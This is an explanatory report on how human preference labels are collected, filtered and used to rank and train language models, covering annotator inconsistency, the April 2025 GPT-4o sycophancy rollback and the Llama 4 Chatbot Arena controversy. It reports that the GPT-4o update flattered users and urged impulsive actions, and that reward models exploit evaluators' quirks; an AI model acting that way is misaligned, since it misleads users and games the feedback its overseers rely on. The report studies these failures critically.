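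The explanations varied by subject. The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, along with seven of the eight factual cases. They classified none of the 18 cases involving values, subjective advice or requested pieces of work that way. Their method partly produced this pattern, because they considered whether a stable preference was plausible for each kind of content when they classified the cases.

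The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains scores for how harmful a request is. Nobody scored the same request twice, so the researchers compared requests that they considered equivalent but differently worded:

| Subject of the two requests | Average scores | People whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find its weaknesses | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
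| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

The request about the app gives the clearest evidence of instability. The averages were almost equal, yet more than a fifth of people changed their score by over 30 points, so the increases and decreases must have roughly cancelled out. For the reactor, the average fell by 15 points, and people may have seen a real difference between "ignoring alarms" in one version and "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms" in the other.

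In four further pairs, the researchers considered one request clearly more harmful. The share of people who scored it more than 15 points *below* the milder one ranged from 3% for requests about grooming children to 11% for requests about self-injury.

### The inconsistency ratio

To compare more subjects, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes such as privacy or self-harm. For each person who had scored at least five requests in a theme, they calculated

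inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same size from that person's scores

If a person's scores have a variance of 450 for privacy and 900 for random sets, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio near 1 means scores within a theme vary as much as scores for unrelated requests. The researchers treat this as a sign of weak or absent preferences, and a ratio well above 1 as a sign of strong instability.

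On average, people's ratios were below 1. In a statistical model, the ratios varied more between themes (standard deviation about 0.19) than between people (about 0.09). Age, education, politics and other personal characteristics predicted almost none of the differences, so a company could not lower the ratios much by recruiting different kinds of people.

However, the ratio doesn't compare two responses to the same question. If someone gives 10 to a question about avoiding self-injury and 95 to a request for self-injury methods, that sensible distinction raises their ratio, while someone who gives 90 to everything about self-harm gets a low one.

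This could help explain the paper's most striking result. People with below-median ratios gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues take to mean that unstable judges are more permissive. Strict judges may instead make fewer distinctions within a theme. The paper also reports that removing people with high ratios reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. But in simulated panels of five, using only the half with low ratios reversed 17 verdicts, and using only the half with high ratios reversed 11. Some of the reversals may therefore come from any change to the panel. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering people this way improves a trained model.

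### Ten labellers, six to four

Suppose ten people compare the two answers about the necklace, and six prefer the short one. A majority label records only that the short answer won, as it would after a vote of ten to none. If a hundred pairs between a terse model and a wordy one all split this way, the majority labels give the terse model 100% of the wins, although people chose it only 60% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 60% win rate corresponds to a gap of 0.41 between the two models' scores, but no finite gap is large enough to give a 100% win rate.

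The majority label also discards who was in the minority. The four people who preferred the long answer may have a stable preference for detail. In that case, each of the ten would repeat their choice if asked again, and the same four would probably prefer longer answers to other questions. A developer could then let users choose how much detail they want.

Alternatively, all ten may be nearly indifferent, each choosing the short answer 60% of the time. A second round would again produce a split near six to four, but each person would repeat their first choice only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A length setting would then be of little use, because nobody has a firm preference.

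The split might also come from a mistake. If six people overlooked a factual error in the short answer, they could easily overlook it again, and their choices would look like a stable preference. Repeating the question can reveal indecision, but someone has to check the facts to find such an error.

Ten labels are also too few to show how a larger group would divide. If the public were evenly split, a random panel of ten would still have a majority of six or more about 75% of the time.

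### Removing disagreement or keeping it

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) treated most disagreement as noise in *HelpSteer2*. They began with three labellers per answer and added two more if the helpfulness scores were more than two points apart. They kept the three labels that agreed most, and removed the pair if those were still too far apart. Together with other quality checks, this excluded about half of the labels. Weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.791.

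For the direct comparisons, the team also removed pairs on which the average preference rounded to zero because labellers had disagreed. They reasoned that such labels could add noise when training a reward model. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better answer, while the same starting model trained on Anthropic's earlier data scored 73.9%. The two datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and instructions, so the filtering may explain only part of the gap.

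The rise in kappa is not evidence that the remaining labels are right, because selecting labels that match raises agreement even when the labels are random. If five people choose between A and B by flipping coins, at least three will always match, and keeping only those three gives perfect agreement. Some of HelpSteer2's improvement came from clearer guidelines, which is a better reason to trust the labels.

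The opposing view is that disagreement is information about users. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) traces this view through research on language data, including a study in which disagreement persisted as researchers collected more labels. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of keeping the disagreement in MultiPref. A reward model trained on majority labels predicted people's preferences with 66.3% accuracy, and one trained on the full spread of labels reached 66.4%. Given one pair of responses that strongly split annotators and one on which they agreed, the second model would identify the split pair about 62% of the time, compared with 46% for the first. Keeping the minority's labels therefore did not reduce accuracy, though the gain was modest.

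The better approach depends on the purpose of the evaluation. When a question has a correct answer, such as whether a summary contradicts its source, disagreement is usually error. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) collected up to six labels per item to find a clear majority and removed poorly performing labellers. A majority can still be wrong, as the developers in CodePrefBench sometimes were, so important cases also need to be checked.

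A company choosing a default length, a tone or a policy on refusals should keep a record of how annotators split, because people with the minority preference are users too. The split also matters for testing an AI judge. Zhang and colleagues found that a judge named a winner on 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs where annotators diverged and 73.1% of those where they agreed, so how often it named a winner didn't show whether people disagreed. An evaluator can instead compare the judge with every labeller, as *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) does, using 600 labels from five people on 120 pairs.

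Zhang and colleagues recommend leaving divisive requests out of general tests of ability. They examined the 50 most divisive requests in WildBench, a benchmark scored by an AI judge, and found that some models complied and others refused on 21 of them. The judge favoured complying every time. A model that refused in line with its developer's policy would therefore lose points. Removing these requests makes the score a better measure of ability, but the developer then needs to test the policy separately.

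The choice of labellers can affect a ranking of models even when one comparison shows no effect. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared MultiPref's experts with its crowdworkers on the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous. The groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs, but both produced the same ranking of six models. Jha estimates that with ten models spread evenly over the same range of win rates, switching groups would change at least one model's rank 86% of the time.

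Studying any of this requires keeping each person's labels and asking some questions twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of items, preferably in a later session. At 50 cents a label, repeating 5% would add $250 to a project of 10,000 labels.

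## GPT-4o and Llama 4 in April 2025: votes used as a target

Model developers use people's choices to rank models, train them and decide which version to release. A bias in those choices that would only slightly distort a ranking can therefore change the models themselves. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that users had liked in tests. The same month, Meta advertised a high Chatbot Arena score for Llama 4 that came from a different version than the one it released.

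### An update that users liked

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, April 28. The rollback took about 24 hours.

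The update had passed most of OpenAI's checks. Results on fixed datasets generally looked good, as did those of the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version before its release. OpenAI uses its A/B tests to measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The company doesn't say on which of these measures the update did better, or by how much.

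Expert testers at OpenAI also talk with each new model. Some said this one "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for it, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company weighed good numbers against a few subjective objections, launched because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

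The testers noticed something that the user tests didn't show, but this doesn't mean that testers are generally more reliable. OpenAI doesn't report how often the testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well. If they object to most updates, one correct objection is weak evidence of their reliability.

The failure of the user tests is easier to explain. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. People may enjoy a flattering answer when they read it and regret following its advice a week later. Averages can also hide rare but serious harm. An update that slightly pleases 99% of users may get a higher average rating even if it encourages the other 1% in a reckless decision.

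OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give testers' impressions more weight, add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models earlier, and base training more on users' long-term satisfaction. The two statements give no evidence of how well these measures worked.

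### How a small leaning grows

The GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal is a score used in training to make some answers more likely than others. A thumbs-up rates one answer, while a pairwise label compares two, but training can amplify a bias in either in the same way.

Suppose that a model answers either plainly or with flattery, that the answers are otherwise equally good, and that people pick the flattering one 55% of the time. On a leaderboard, the damage is limited. A model that always flatters would win 55% of its battles against an equally good model that never does. Training applies the same leaning repeatedly. A simplified version has four steps:

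1. The model writes two answers to each request. At first, 10% of its answers are flattering.
2. A person picks one of the two, or a reward model that has learned people's choices does.
3. Training changes the model so that flattery is as common in its new answers as it was in the chosen ones.
4. The process starts again with the changed model.

If p is the share of flattering answers, both answers flatter with probability p², and exactly one does with probability 2p(1 − p). The share in the next round is therefore

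p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.55 = p + 0.1p(1 − p).

| Rounds of training | Flattering answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 10 | 23% |
| 23 | 51% |
| 44 | 90% |

After these 44 rounds, people still prefer flattery by only 55 to 45, but the model now flatters nine times out of ten. Collecting more labels would not help, because the error is systematic.

Real training doesn't proceed in such neat rounds, and it usually includes something that pulls the other way. OpenAI says that its primary reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check, and believes that the combined changes weakened its influence. Suppose a flattering answer scores 3 points lower than a plain one on the primary signal and 7 points higher on user feedback. If the two signals have weights of 80% and 20%, flattery changes the total score by

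−3 × 0.8 + 7 × 0.2 = −1.

With weights of 60% and 40%, the change is

−3 × 0.6 + 7 × 0.4 = +1.

Training would discourage flattery with the first set of weights and encourage it with the second, even though each answer's scores on the two signals stay the same. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights. It calls this explanation an early assessment and says changes to memory and to the freshness of the data may also have contributed. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

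A trained model may also take a rewarded trait further than any answer that people rated. If a reward model learns from mild compliments that praise earns a higher score, it may score extravagant praise even higher. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the case describes sycophancy as a model exploiting quirks in its human evaluators without improving its answers. Training had similarly exaggerated what labellers rewarded in the 2019 summarising model, which learned to copy whole sentences.

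The A/B test was a poor check on this process because it drew on the same kind of evidence as the training. If users give a thumbs-up to agreeable answers, training on their ratings makes the model more agreeable, and similar users will then prefer it in the test.

### The Llama 4 that voters saw

Meta announced two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on April 5, 2025. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a score of 1417 for Maverick on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. The announcement attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", which was different from the version people could download.

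LMArena responded with a statement, which the blogger Willison (2025) reproduced on April 8. LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta had not interpreted the rules as LMArena expected. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the downloadable version to the site.

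The experimental version had ranked second. The released version ranked 32nd on April 12, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In the published battles, the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. Yet style control, the site's adjustment for length and formatting, lowered it only to fifth. Either the adjustment missed much of what voters liked, or the two versions differed in more than style.

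A fall of 30 places probably exaggerates the difference, because many models had almost the same score. The Decoder also notes that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a low place on this leaderboard did not necessarily mean a weak model. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks the released version 15th of 101 models on an index of capability tests, as of its release. The two rankings cover different sets of models, but the index suggests that the released Maverick was reasonably capable and lacked some of the qualities that won votes.

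Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. He said that services running the new models needed time to get their software working properly. That might explain some of the poor results people reported, but not why Meta had advertised the score of a version it didn't release.

### Why the best of many variants scores too high

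Developers can also turn votes into a target by testing several variants and releasing the one with the best score. Some of its lead will be luck, because even equally good variants would get different scores.

Suppose a company submits ten identical models, each of which would win exactly half its battles in the long run. After 1,000 votes, the standard error of each win rate is 1.6 percentage points. Some models will be lucky and others unlucky, and on average the best of the ten will have won about 52.4%. LMArena's scale converts a win rate w into a lead over the opponent of

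400 × log₁₀(w / (1 − w)) points,

so the company can report a model about 17 points above its true level. The table gives the expected excess for other cases, assuming evenly matched opponents of known strength and no ties:

| Identical variants | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

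New votes reduce the excess because the model's earlier luck doesn't affect them. If the best of the ten collects another 1,000 votes and wins half of them, its overall win rate falls to about 51.2%, and the excess to 8 points. Discarding the votes the company used to choose the model would remove the excess completely.

### The dispute over private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* argues that this kind of private testing had distorted Chatbot Arena. Most of its researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and the others work for universities and a research institute. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 (43 including those on the image leaderboard), ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. The private variants' scores are not public, so nobody outside Meta and the site can tell how much selection contributed to the score of 1417.

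The researchers also submitted the same Cohere model twice without telling the site. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical models' confidence intervals overlap, so their scores do not really differ. That is correct, and it is also why it is misleading for a company to choose the higher score, 1069, which is higher only by luck.

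The main disagreement is about the size of the effect. LMArena simulated identical submissions and found a gain of only about 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 in the table above. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports much larger gains from a simulation, but its figures conflict. The summary of results gives about 100 points from ten variants, while the detailed account gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena objects in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that such a result depends entirely on how much the simulated variants differ, and that the researchers chose that amount arbitrarily.

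LMArena's simulation includes only luck, while the other also includes real differences between variants. LMArena considers selection on real differences a benefit, because a benchmark should help companies find their best model. This is persuasive if "best" means most popular with voters, but less so if voters have a systematic bias. Suppose that 27 variants are equally good by their developers' standards, but differences in chattiness spread their voting scores with a standard deviation of 20 points. The most popular variant would be expected to score about 40 points above the average. Fresh votes would confirm this lead, because the new voters would like chattiness too.

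Companies can also train on data from Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared about 30%. To measure the benefit, the researchers trained three copies of a small model, using 0%, 30% and 70% Chatbot Arena data. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site, their win rates against one of Meta's small models were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% respectively. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not improve.

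LMArena points out that an AI judge decided the ArenaHard results, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would have won more human votes. The flat MMLU scores are also weak evidence of overfitting, because a model can become better at following requests or explaining its answers without getting more factual questions right.

The two sides also disagree about whether the practice was secret. LMArena says its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and Willison (2024) quoted such a rule that April. But the quoted passage doesn't mention testing many variants, and in its reply LMArena promised to state that permission explicitly in future. LMArena also denies favouring large companies. It says anyone may submit as many variants as its capacity allows, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. But smaller developers could hardly benefit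 from this permission without knowing about it.

### New rules and new targets

On May 27, 2025, LMArena published rules that treated a model's score as provisional if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The score stayed provisional until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes. If the site pools those votes with 3,000 earlier ones that overstate the score by 11 points, the combined score is still about 7 points too high. In September, the site extended the rule to every model it had first tested anonymously, and called their scores "preliminary".

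A later version of the rules, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, addresses the Llama 4 case more directly. A company that wants a score listed before its model is generally available must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Companies may still test several variants in private. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had recommended limiting the number of private variants, for example to three at a time, and permanently publishing every score.

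Arena has also begun to measure more than votes. In June 2026 it launched a leaderboard for AI agents that uses signs of success or failure in real sessions, such as whether users download the files an agent produces or express disapproval. In October it added an Alignment Index, which measures failures such as unauthorised actions and false reports that a task is finished. These measures could catch faults that users miss when they vote quickly, but they can also be biased, and developers can optimise for them too. Until September 30, 2026, Arena's score for "steerability" counted only whether an agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. An agent that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to earn credit, and one that made none could not earn any. A company that used that score to choose between variants could have released the one that needed more correction.
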